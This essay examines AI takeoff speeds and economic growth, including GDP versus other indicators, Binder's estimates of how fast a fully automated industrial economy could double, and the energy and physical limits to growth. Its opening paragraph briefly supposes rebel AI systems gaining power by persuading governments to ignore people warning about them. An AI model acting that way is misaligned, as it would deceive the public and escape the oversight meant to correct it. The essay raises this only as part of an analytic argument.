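Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could easily come before world growth speeds up. To transform the economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers in a great many jobs, and companies have to design products and build factories. Gaining political power may take much less. A single system that cost $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive for most office work, but a political faction could still find it worth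 the money. Rebel AI systems might not even have to fight if they could persuade governments to ignore the people warning about them.

His main historical example is European colonialism. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, and by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not clearly take off until around 1850. Even so, in Maddison's figures, growth averaged 0.17% a year between 1000 and 1700, roughly ten times the rate of the previous millennium. Someone with good data might have noticed the change, but they could not have predicted from the growth rate which societies were about to conquer others.

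New technology can even slow growth at first. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo, cited research on steam engines, electric motors and computers, which found that companies may have to reorganise at great expense before they benefit. Productivity could therefore fall during an important advance.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with Kokotajlo about the order of events. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be a very obvious warning. The discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* quotes Christiano's view that output growth is a good barometer of AI's other effects, including military advantage. A country that can produce much more of everything, including weapons, fuel and computers,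 can usually afford a stronger army. Christiano also told Kokotajlo that AI products will take much less time to develop than past products, so companies could put one version to work before a much better one arrived.

Another advantage of GDP is that statisticians already measure it. Kokotajlo would rather ask whether there have been warning shots (smaller failures that people can learn from), how many groups have advanced AI, how different their systems are, how worried people are, and how strange the world has become. These questions are closer to what he cares about, but he admits that they have no precise criteria. Two people could disagree about how strange the world was in the same year.

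Christiano's argument is stronger for power that comes from production than for power that comes from hacking or persuasion, which may need little more than computers. Even military power, which depends on the quantity of drones and shells, could rise hugely with little effect on chained GDP if the prices of those weapons collapsed. The link between resources and power is therefore a good reason to watch the economy, but not to watch GDP alone.

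### Other signs of an economic break

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus published a list of such signs in a 2021 paper that asked whether an "economic singularity", in which growth accelerates without any obvious limit, was approaching. He concluded that it was not near. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project that involves Trammell, now follows 12 indicators, six of which appear below.

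| Indicator | Expected change in an AI growth explosion | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates | Rise sharply | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Strong |
| Capital's share of the value of electronics, including suppliers | Rises towards 100% | Neutral |
| Energy use | Grows faster | Neutral |
| Electricity generation | Grows faster | Mild |
| Total output | Grows faster | Neutral |

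Rising interest rates could be the earliest sign of the transformation, because rates depend partly on what people expect. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save today and will want a high return for doing so. Companies would also compete to borrow if a $30,000 chip could pay for itself within months, as in Besiroglu's example. But rates can rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing, and they wouldn't rise in advance if investors didn't see the change coming.

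Capital's share of income is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. In a fully automated economy, it would approach 100%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab currently rates this indicator "strong", which means it is higher than in at least 95% of simulations based on its past behaviour. The rating is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the simulations assume that any earlier trend stopped in 2010. An indicator can therefore earn it just by continuing to rise as it did before, and capital's share has been rising since long before modern AI. The only other indicator rated "strong", the share of software and research in business assets, also continues an old trend. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

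A more specific measure is the share of a product's price that goes to owners rather than workers, counted across its whole supply chain. Some of the price of a cup of coffee goes to the barista and some to the café's owners. The rest pays for beans, cups and electricity, whose producers also pay workers and owners. Trammell adds up all the payments to owners. If they reached 100% of the price for some product, he told Epoch AI, everyone on Earth could die and machines would keep making it. For semiconductors the share has stayed at about half, although the detailed data come out only every five years. A rise would show that machines were getting closer to reproducing themselves, perhaps years before total output changed.

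Energy use and counts of physical goods avoid the problem of changing weights because they don't depend on prices. Trammell recommends energy use as a measure of how quickly civilisation is using up the resources of the universe. However, energy use can also miss important changes. If the computers in the two-good example became 100 times more efficient, they could do 100 times as much work with no extra electricity. Counts of goods ignore differences in quality, so a million obsolete robots count for as much as a million good ones.

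In an economy where robots build robots, a more direct measure of growth than GDP is the time factories take to duplicate themselves and the mines and power stations that supply them. That time depends on materials, energy and machinery, and chaining doesn't affect it.

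## Binder's estimate of how fast automated factories could reproduce themselves

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated this duplication time in 2026 from US government records of what American industries buy from one another. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he concludes that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. For this headline figure, he assumes that machines can do all the work but that technology does not otherwise advance. The full calculation is in his four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

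### The von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table lists what each industry needs from every other. For aluminium smelting, for example, it gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the prediction was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for war. American officials survey businesses every five years and take years to compile the results, so the latest detailed tables cover 2017. Other official tables give the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

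Binder removes human labour from these tables and puts robots and computers in its place. He then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it used everything it made to make more of itself. This is the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it. If nobody consumes anything, output has only three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital

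In an economy with one industry, the growth rate is therefore whatever output remains after materials and wear, divided by the capital. With many industries, the equation becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of each industry, and *A*, *D* and *B* are tables of the materials, replacements and capital that each industry needs per unit of output. The highest possible growth rate *g* comes with one particular mix of industries, in which all of them grow in step. Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, points out that this rate is finite even if wages are zero, and that it is also the highest rate of profit such an economy could pay.

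A small example can be solved by hand. Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine shops, and both use the same kind of machine. In a steelworks, each machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. In a machine shop, each machine turns 20 tonnes of steel into two new machines a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Making *y* new machines a year requires 10*y* tonnes of steel. This takes *y* machines, half in the steelworks and half in the machine shops, so a stock of *K* machines can make *K* new ones a year. Of these, 0.1*K* replace worn-out machines and the rest add to the stock. This gives *K* = 0.1*K* + *gK*, so the growth rate *g* is 0.9 a year. New machines start work immediately, so growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles every ln 2 / 0.9 years, or about nine months.

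Growth also depends on the mix of industries. With 100 machines split evenly between steelworks and machine shops, the economy makes 100 more in a year and loses ten. If 80 were in steelworks and 20 in machine shops, it could make only 40, and growth would start at 0.3 a year instead of 0.9. Steel would pile up until the owners had built more machine shops.

If each machine needs a human operator, growth stops when every worker has a machine. If robots operate the machines instead, and each robot takes a tenth as much work to make as a machine and wears out just as quickly, growth continues at a rate of 0.81 per year and the economy doubles about every ten months. The robots slow growth only slightly because most of the work still goes into making the machines.

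### The results for 398 American industries

Binder's model has 398 industries instead of two, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. His central estimate for the cost of a robot body is $30,000. Each robot replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. Binder uses the same estimate of the brain's computing power as Besiroglu did in his payback calculation.

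The result also depends on how many hours factories run. Binder's main case assumes "emergency utilisation", the level of production that American manufacturers tell the Census Bureau they could sustain in a national emergency. The table uses his revised figures from May 2026, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| What the estimate includes | Continuous growth rate | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
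|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories running their present hours | 0.61 | 84% | 14 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 75% | 15 months |
| Emergency utilisation | 0.788 | 120% | 10.6 months |
| Construction delays, and mines that need twice as much capital | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 38% | 26 months |

At the central price estimates, the cost of robots and computing has little effect on the doubling time, because even an economy with free labour has to build steelworks and power stations. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present factory hours would rise from about 15 months to just over two years. Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. This understates the change, but the economy would still grow by well over 30% a year.

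The cost of a worker matters much more in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula than in Binder's estimate. Adding a $100,000 robot to that cost cuts growth from 30% to 7% in their formula. It lets producers replace machines with workers, so about 70% of investment goes to AI workers whatever they cost. Binder keeps each industry's mix of inputs fixed, so robots and chips remain a small part of the total.

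Poorer ores would slow growth only a little, because mining is a small industry. Doubling the copper in use would require mining around 800 million tonnes, roughly as much as people have mined in all of history. The ore's copper content would fall from about 0.5% to 0.37%, so each tonne of metal would need more digging and equipment. Binder estimates that the decline in metal ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring.

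Oil is a harder limit. Binder estimates that building an economy five times the present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but current technology could extract only about 1,500 billion more. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate. If the economy switched entirely to electricity from solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, Binder expects doubling its size to take closer to two years than one.

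Construction delays matter more the faster the economy grows. If the rest of the economy doubles every ten months, it doubles more than twice in the two years a factory might take to build, and the factory's materials could have contributed to that growth if used elsewhere. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average delay means about a year of construction. That pace is demanding but not unprecedented, since Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

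The last row of the table allows for consumption. In the standard theory of saving, people choose a growth rate of (*λ* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *λ* is the von Neumann rate, *ρ* is the rate at which they discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them. Most estimates of *η* are between 1 and 2, so people would choose to grow at the full von Neumann rate only if they were unusually patient. Binder's illustration gives growth of 38% a year, which is much closer to the 30% threshold for explosive growth than the headline figure of annual doubling is.

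All of these rates describe physical output. Binder does not convert them into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to mean anything. An economy's physical output could therefore grow 38% a year while statisticians reported much lower GDP growth, as in Trammell's examples.

The American data do not seem unusual. Binder repeated a simpler version of the calculation for 18 rich countries and found similar rates in most of them. He left Ireland out of the average because multinational companies shift profits there, and the United Kingdom because its capital data looked unreliable.

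### The years needed to rebuild industry

An economy can grow at the von Neumann rate only once it has the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from that mix. The United States has many houses, shops and hospitals but relatively few machine-tool factories. Binder therefore modelled the fastest route from today's mix to the right one, while keeping everyone's consumption at its current level.

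Machinery and metals could double within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy would take the longest of the essential industries, because it is already large and power stations are expensive. Binder uses energy output as his best single measure of the size of the economy. The table shows how many years energy output would take to grow, assuming no construction delays.

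| Energy output | Factories running their present hours | Emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With a half-year delay on all construction and half of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at emergency utilisation, and the second takes another 2.3. Demolishing unneeded buildings for their materials would save at most a few months. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

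These figures assume that the whole economy takes part, but a small part of it could be enough for rapid growth. In a simpler model, investors build a separate automated economy that reinvests everything it makes, much like the robot city Patel imagined in a desert. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP in it each year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. Because the automated economy grows exponentially, a government that limited this investment to 0.1% of GDP would delay the doubling by only about seven years.

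Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and the early years might not feel like an age of plenty. A household might first notice that roof repairs had become very expensive. Factories would run longer hours and might hire more people while the boom lasted.

### Production designed for machines

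American companies chose their 2017 production methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, robots would be cheap and every machine would have to pay for itself quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow if producers adapted their methods to these conditions without inventing anything new.

Binder is most confident about the savings from removing things that exist only for people, such as offices, driver's cabs, locker rooms and car parks. With delays set separately for each industry, these savings raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so what the machine produced after its first few years would hardly matter. Adding cheaper, shorter-lived equipment,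 better management and more robots in place of specialised machinery raises the rate to 1.28.

Some of the fastest production methods are old. The von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with machinery. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a modern one that employs five but needs far more equipment. The modern mill makes sense when wages are high, but the old one is better when robots are cheap, because it needs less capital per tonne of steel. Growth reaches 1.7 to 1.8 when Binder combines the best methods from five years between 1947 and 2017 with most of the other changes.

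Binder's central range is 1 to 2, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper half of this range is much less certain than the original estimate. For example, Binder used the AI model Claude to judge how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, and he had no measurements to check those judgements against.

Delays also make further improvements less valuable. In a simple economy where capital produces *σ* times its own value each year and new capital takes *τ* years to start work, the growth rate satisfies

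*g* × exp(*gτ*) = *σ*

With a half-year delay, doubling *σ* from 1 to 2 raises growth only from 0.70 to 1.13. An engineer who had made a cruder estimate suggested in reply to Binder that smaller machines could avoid some of the delay, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. The engineer's self-copying machine shop would double in about five weeks if everything in it were shrunk to a fifth of its normal size. But it would then have to build full-sized products, a step that has no equivalent in Binder's model.

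### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

Energy is the main obstacle to faster growth in an economy that doesn't burn fossil fuels. In the last part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from an automated economy without offices or other human facilities, which could grow at a rate of 1.15 per year and double in seven months. If its electricity came from today's solar panels, the rate would fall to 0.48 and the doubling time would rise to 17 months.

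Today's solar panels take about a year to produce as much energy as it took to make them. This energy payback time limits how fast a power system can grow when it supplies the energy for its own expansion. If a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces ten units a day, its payback time is ten days and the system's growth rate can't exceed 0.1 a day.

Much of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. With help from Claude, Binder designed a solar power system that only has to last one year. Its panels are sheets of plastic film that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and contain two extremely thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that turns light into electricity. Robots unroll the sheets on the ground and fasten them with steel staples. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry power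 1,000 kilometres to the factories.

| What the estimate includes | Highest growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, cables and batteries | 35 | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories that make them | 20 | 13 days |
| Delays in production and construction | 16 | 16 days |

Other versions of the design, with different cable lengths and with or without batteries, double in 9 to 23 days. Even if the equipment came from factories like today's instead of Binder's lighter ones, the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries could double in about a month, not counting delays.

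Some parts of this system do not yet exist in a usable form. Manufacturers don't make these double-layered perovskite panels on a large scale, and researchers have shown one battery catalyst working for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. The panels would use up the world's known reserves of iodine and caesium by the time they supplied about 100 terawatts, or five times present human energy use. Producers could take iodine from seawater instead, but would probably have to design panels without caesium.

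Even if the power system can double in 16 days, the whole economy may not be able to. Binder calculates that if energy were free, the economy's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks better technology could speed up mining and smelting, but is much less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need longer supply chains.

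### The appearance of a maximally growing economy

Machinery, metals and construction dominate the economy that grows at the von Neumann rate. Binder describes most of its workers as robotic arms in factories, self-driving excavators and cranes, and mobile machines of many sizes. This economy makes almost nothing for households, and nearly all factory output goes to other factories, mines or power stations. Americans today, by contrast, consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces things that have worn out.

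Someone driving past would see building sites, steelworks and fields of plastic film, but few offices or car parks. Life at home could stay much the same if people keep consuming what they do now, as Binder's model of the transition assumes. Owners could also use the same machines and materials to build houses. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months by Binder's estimate, and so would the goods and services reaching people.

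The researcher Carl Shulman argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that building things a hundred or a thousand times faster than today is plausible because such an increase has already happened once. About 10 million early humans lived with stone axes and very little else, and 8 billion people now produce vastly more of everything. A country with twice as many people builds twice as many power stations because it has twice as many builders, and Shulman expects the same to be true of robots.

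Shulman accepts that rich countries now restrict building heavily. In New York and San Francisco, legal limits have pushed the price of housing to several times the cost of construction. But China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly, and he thinks more places would allow this if the rewards were much larger. What residents saw around them would therefore depend a good deal on local law. One valley might fill with factories within a few years while the next, under a stricter planning authority, looked as it does now.

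Shulman also says that if people captured 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, each person's share would be about a million watts, compared with a few thousand today. That would power 10,000 human-sized robots per person if the machines were as efficient as human bodies. Even strict planning rules could hardly keep the landscape looking ordinary at that stage.

### Chips, demand and the likelihood of an explosion

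Some readers of the series thought that chip manufacture would hold growth back. One argued that doubling the production of advanced semiconductors every year would be difficult with current technology, even with enormous spending, because the industry is complex and takes a long time to expand. A shortage might appear only after several doublings. Another reader suggested that production of older chips would be much easier to expand than production of the newest, which need highly specialised lithography machines to print their circuits.

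Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that the economy in his first calculation already has the best mix of industries for growth. He said that chips are a small part of its capital even if they cost much more than he assumes, and that the economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. He admitted that he had not studied the industry in detail and that the model might not show a shortage within a larger sector. He also said that AI needing 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain could slow growth considerably, though he didn't expect this to last long.

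His reply is convincing about the long run, but less so about the first few years. The model of the transition divides the economy into only 71 sectors, so it combines the most advanced chips with other electronics. A shortage of a few specialised machines could delay the first doubling without greatly affecting the eventual growth rate. In the final part of the series, Binder himself wrote that chips and robots could plausibly slow growth more than energy would.

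Another reader asked, as Patel had, who would want all the output. Others answered that the owners of automated factories could want more factories, or weapons to compete with their rivals. The reader who had asked thought this was possible, but a peculiar special case rather than a normal extension of today's economy.

Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output, mainly because they compete with one another. Suppose two countries start out equal and could both grow at a rate of 0.8, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second and could build twice as many drones. Binder relies less on consumer demand, but he estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

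That would provide enough demand to start an explosion, but not to sustain one for long. At a doubling every 14 months, output rises tenfold in just under four years. After that, growth would continue only if people found new things to want, or if rivals kept building to avoid falling behind. The rivals would lose that reason to build if they reached an agreement or one of them won.

Vasco Grilo raised a more general objection when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the von Neumann rate is the fastest an economy could grow with given methods if it were fully automated and its owners reinvested everything, and an input-output table doesn't show whether either condition will be met.

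Binder argues separately that it probably would happen after AGI. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he doubts that regulation could prevent it worldwide, because countries that banned the robots would fall behind those that allowed them. He thinks slow adoption would delay it by a few years at most. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

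These arguments are less certain than the calculation because they depend on how governments and companies behave. Competition between countries makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but construction permits, power lines and chip factories could still come more slowly than the model assumes. Binder's figures do show that a shortage of metal or machinery would not hold a fully automated economy to 2% growth. He concludes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. An economist who expects full automation could still forecast 2%, but would have to explain what stops people from building the factories.

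## How long growth can last before it needs all the Sun's energy

Binder's figures suggest that an automated economy could grow very quickly, but they don't show for how long. The energy supply sets a limit. In Binder's estimate that allows for consumption, physical output doubles every 26 months. If energy use grew at the same rate, in about 28 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

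### Years to each energy ceiling

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate such limits with a short formula. Energy use that starts at *D*₀ and grows at a continuous rate *r* reaches *D*₀ exp(*rt*) after *t* years. Setting this equal to a ceiling *C* and taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*C* / *D*₀) / *r*

The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 8,600 times present energy use, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 9.1. For the Sun's whole output, the logarithm is 30.6. Each doubling of energy use adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the logarithm, so energy use would match the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 13 doublings and the Sun's whole output after about 44.

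For a yearly growth rate *g*, *r* is ln(1 + *g*). The table uses yearly rates and assumes that energy use grows without interruption, starting today.

| Growth in energy use per year | Years to use all sunlight reaching the Earth | Years to use the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 458 | 1,544 |
| 3% | 307 | 1,035 |
| 15% | 65 | 219 |
| 30% | 35 | 117 |
| 100% (annual doubling) | 13 | 44 |

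At a continuous rate of 100%, the last row would be 9 and 31 years.

Finding much more energy would extend growth only a little, because the time it takes to reach an energy ceiling rises with the logarithm of that ceiling. A ceiling ten times higher would take another 78 years to reach at 3% annual growth, and nine at 30%. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to supply present energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use grew 3% a year, the deuterium would last about 690 years, and at 30% it would last about 86.

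Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% rate in the table from the growth in AI's electricity use over the past five years, whereas world energy use as a whole grew 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly a quarter of a per cent of all energy. If its use grew 15% a year, AI would need about 40 years to match the world's present energy use and another 65 to reach the sunlight ceiling. Nachtrieb and Smith also list things that could slow this growth sooner, such as electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training text.

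Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if industry moved into space, and the paper calls collecting solar power there "the obvious next step". The arithmetic doesn't depend on the company's interests, and others have reached similar results. In 1964 Kardashev calculated that energy use growing 1% a year would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes 2.3% growth a year, which makes energy use grow tenfold every century. He calculates that it would reach the sunlight ceiling in just over 400 years and the Sun's whole output in 1,300.

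Kardashev's and Murphy's estimates differ almost entirely because they assume different growth rates. Murphy's higher rate shortens the time until growth needs all the Sun's energy by about 1,800 years, while starting from 18 terawatts instead of Kardashev's 4 shortens it by only about 150.

Murphy chose 2.3% partly for convenience. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), an earlier version of his calculation on the blog Do the Math, reports that American energy use had grown 2.9% a year since 1650. He stresses that he is not predicting centuries of such growth, and thinks energy use may well peak within decades.

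The formula gives the consequences of a growth rate but no reason to expect that rate to last, and people who expected the growth of their own time to continue have been badly wrong. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed growth of 7% a year, which fitted the data he had, according to *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024). At that rate, energy use would have risen about 30-fold by now, but it has roughly tripled. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) revisits von Hoerner's work and finds that slower growth has removed or delayed the catastrophes he feared.

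### Waste heat on the Earth

On Earth, heat becomes a problem before people run out of sunlight. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it, and a moving car warms its brakes, its tyres and the air. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get hotter to radiate more.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from a simple energy balance. The Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If people add *Q* watts of waste heat per square metre, the surface warms from its present 288 kelvin (15 °C) by

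Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

*Q* is now about 0.04 watts, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases people have added. The table applies the formula to the temperature thresholds Balbi and Lingam discuss, and also to the boiling point of water.

| Warming from waste heat alone | Likely effect | Energy use compared with today | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
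|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 520 times | 212 | 24 |
| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for people | 1,070 times | 236 | 27 |
| 42 °C | The Earth starts to lose its oceans | 4,400 times | 284 | 32 |
| 85 °C | Water boils | 11,000 times | 315 | 35 |

The first three thresholds come before energy use equals the sunlight reaching the Earth. Real temperatures would probably be higher than the formula gives, because it leaves out atmospheric changes that would add to the warming. Nachtrieb and Smith consider only the boiling point, which they place about 14 doublings away. Their figure implies a starting temperature of about −18 °C, which the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average temperature brings boiling about one doubling closer, but people would be in serious trouble long before then.

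Clean energy doesn't solve this problem. Fusion would end carbon emissions, but it would release as much heat as coal for the same energy. Solar panels on the ground do better, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add about 30% as much heat as a fusion plant supplying the same energy. That delays the warming by less than two doublings of energy use. Real panels are less efficient, so they would delay it less. Covering the whole planet with ideal panels would warm it by about 27 °C.

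People could also shade the Earth with mirrors or reflective particles, as Balbi and Lingam note, but this has a limit too. With its present atmosphere and temperature, the Earth radiates 238 watts per square metre. Even if people blocked all sunlight and lived in the dark, they could release only that much waste heat without warming the planet, or about 6,000 times present energy use.

Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down would make the heating worse, because most of that light would otherwise have missed the Earth. To avoid this heating, people would have to move the factories and computers that use the energy into space, as well as the panels that collect it. There, the factories and computers could radiate their heat without warming the Earth.

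### The speed of light

Growth can't stay exponential for long once it needs more than the Sun's energy. Nothing travels faster than light, so after *t* years an expanding civilisation can reach only the stars within *t* light-years. The volume of space within that distance grows with *t*³, and so, roughly, does the number of stars. The volume rises eightfold between year 100 and year 200, but the next eightfold rise takes 200 years and the one after that takes 400. Its annual growth rate is 3/*t*, which falls from 3% in year 100 to 0.3% in year 1,000.

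To keep its energy supply growing at a continuous rate *r*, a civilisation with a territory of radius *R* has to expand its edge at a speed of *rR*/3. The required speed reaches the speed of light *c* when *R* = 3*c*/*r*. At 3% growth a year, the limit is about 100 light-years from the Sun, and at 30%, about 11. An economy that doubled every year would reach it at 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

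Using the energy of other stars would not prolong growth much. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, continuous 15% growth would use the Sun's whole output after 204 years and hit the light-speed limit only about 33 years later. At Murphy's 2.3%, energy use would match the output of the whole galaxy 1,100 years after it matched the Sun's, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

Some writers have concluded that a civilisation at this limit would collapse. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes a 2002 argument by McInnes, who called the boundary a "light cage". If the population grew 1% a year, settlers would reach it after about 8,000 years, 300 light-years from home, and would then become increasingly crowded. With slower ships, the cage would be much smaller, but settlers would reach it only slightly sooner.

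*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) replies that the prediction of collapse treats all the settlements as one shared economy. Separate settlements could fail while others went on spreading, as human tribes once did. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that exponential growth could continue, because emigration beyond the solar system adds resources only polynomially. Anders Sandberg pointed this out in refining an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, which Unenumerated (2009) discusses.

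People might get more energy from the solar system than the Sun's light provides if they find ways to use matter directly. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* speculates about civilisations that feed a star's gas to a black hole or another dense object. The black-hole systems it lists release about 18 million times as much energy a year as the Sun. Even that supply would extend growth of 30% a year by only 64 years.

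### Growth in value without growth in energy

All these calculations are about energy use, but GDP measures the value of goods and services. A better song or a more accurate diagnosis may need no more energy than a worse one, so the economy might keep growing after energy use has stopped growing.

Decoupling has been slow so far. According to Murphy, the energy needed for each dollar of world output has fallen by about 1.1% a year, so energy use has grown about 2% a year while output has grown about 3%. Some of the apparent progress in individual countries comes from moving industry abroad. Murphy cites a study that found this in Switzerland.

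At this pace, decoupling would barely slow the growth of energy use in a fast-growing economy. If output grew 30% a year and energy per unit of output fell 1.1% a year, energy use would still grow 28.6% a year. It would match the sunlight reaching the Earth in 36 years, compared with 35 without decoupling. If AI made energy efficiency improve ten times as fast, it would take 62 years.

Efficiency also has limits. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their energy into motion, and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Computers probably have much more room to improve. But cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, and Pueyo (2018) warns in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that extreme efficiency could bring an extreme rise in use.

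People could instead spend more on things that need little energy. Murphy argues that this can't continue indefinitely either. Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when their supply stops growing, and total output continues to grow 2.3% a year. Physical goods would make up 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would be almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody could produce any more. One rich person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that essential goods will keep some minimum share of spending, and that growth will stop when their share falls to that minimum.

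The first part of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow for real GDP. Suppose half of all spending always goes on physical goods in fixed supply, while the quality of everything else improves 4% a year. By the rule statisticians use, real GDP grows 2% a year, even as physical goods become more and more expensive compared with everything else. Scarce essentials would slow growth, as live music does in Trammell's examples, but they would end it only if people ran out of ways to improve everything else without using more energy.

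Such growth might also do little to help people get essentials. Pueyo agrees that GDP could keep rising, for instance through trade in online services, but warns that poorer people might not be able to afford food if its price rose too.

A civilisation could expand into space without using huge amounts of energy. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* discusses ten scenarios for the Earth's technology 1,000 years from now. In one, people have access to resources from Venus to Neptune but use only about a third more energy than today. Only one scenario, in which AI expands through the solar system, passes the usual threshold for a Type I civilisation. These scenarios are imagined, so they show that wide expansion with modest energy use is coherent, but not that it is likely.

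### Two per cent growth for 8,200 years

Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that even ordinary growth can't continue for very long by historical standards. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He expects growth to stagnate, collapse or speed up until it reaches the limits. If output doubled every year, growth could continue for at most about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, for at most 20 years.

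Karnofsky based this on an earlier calculation by Hanson, who assumed that the economy would keep doubling every 15 years, which would multiply it by 10^200 in ten thousand years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's calculation to argue that growth will eventually be close to zero.

Hanson's pessimism is compatible with his speculation that the economy might soon double every few days, because the faster an economy doubles, the sooner it reaches whatever limits exist. In a post on Econlib (2009), Bryan Caplan found it strange that Hanson had become so pessimistic, given that speculation.

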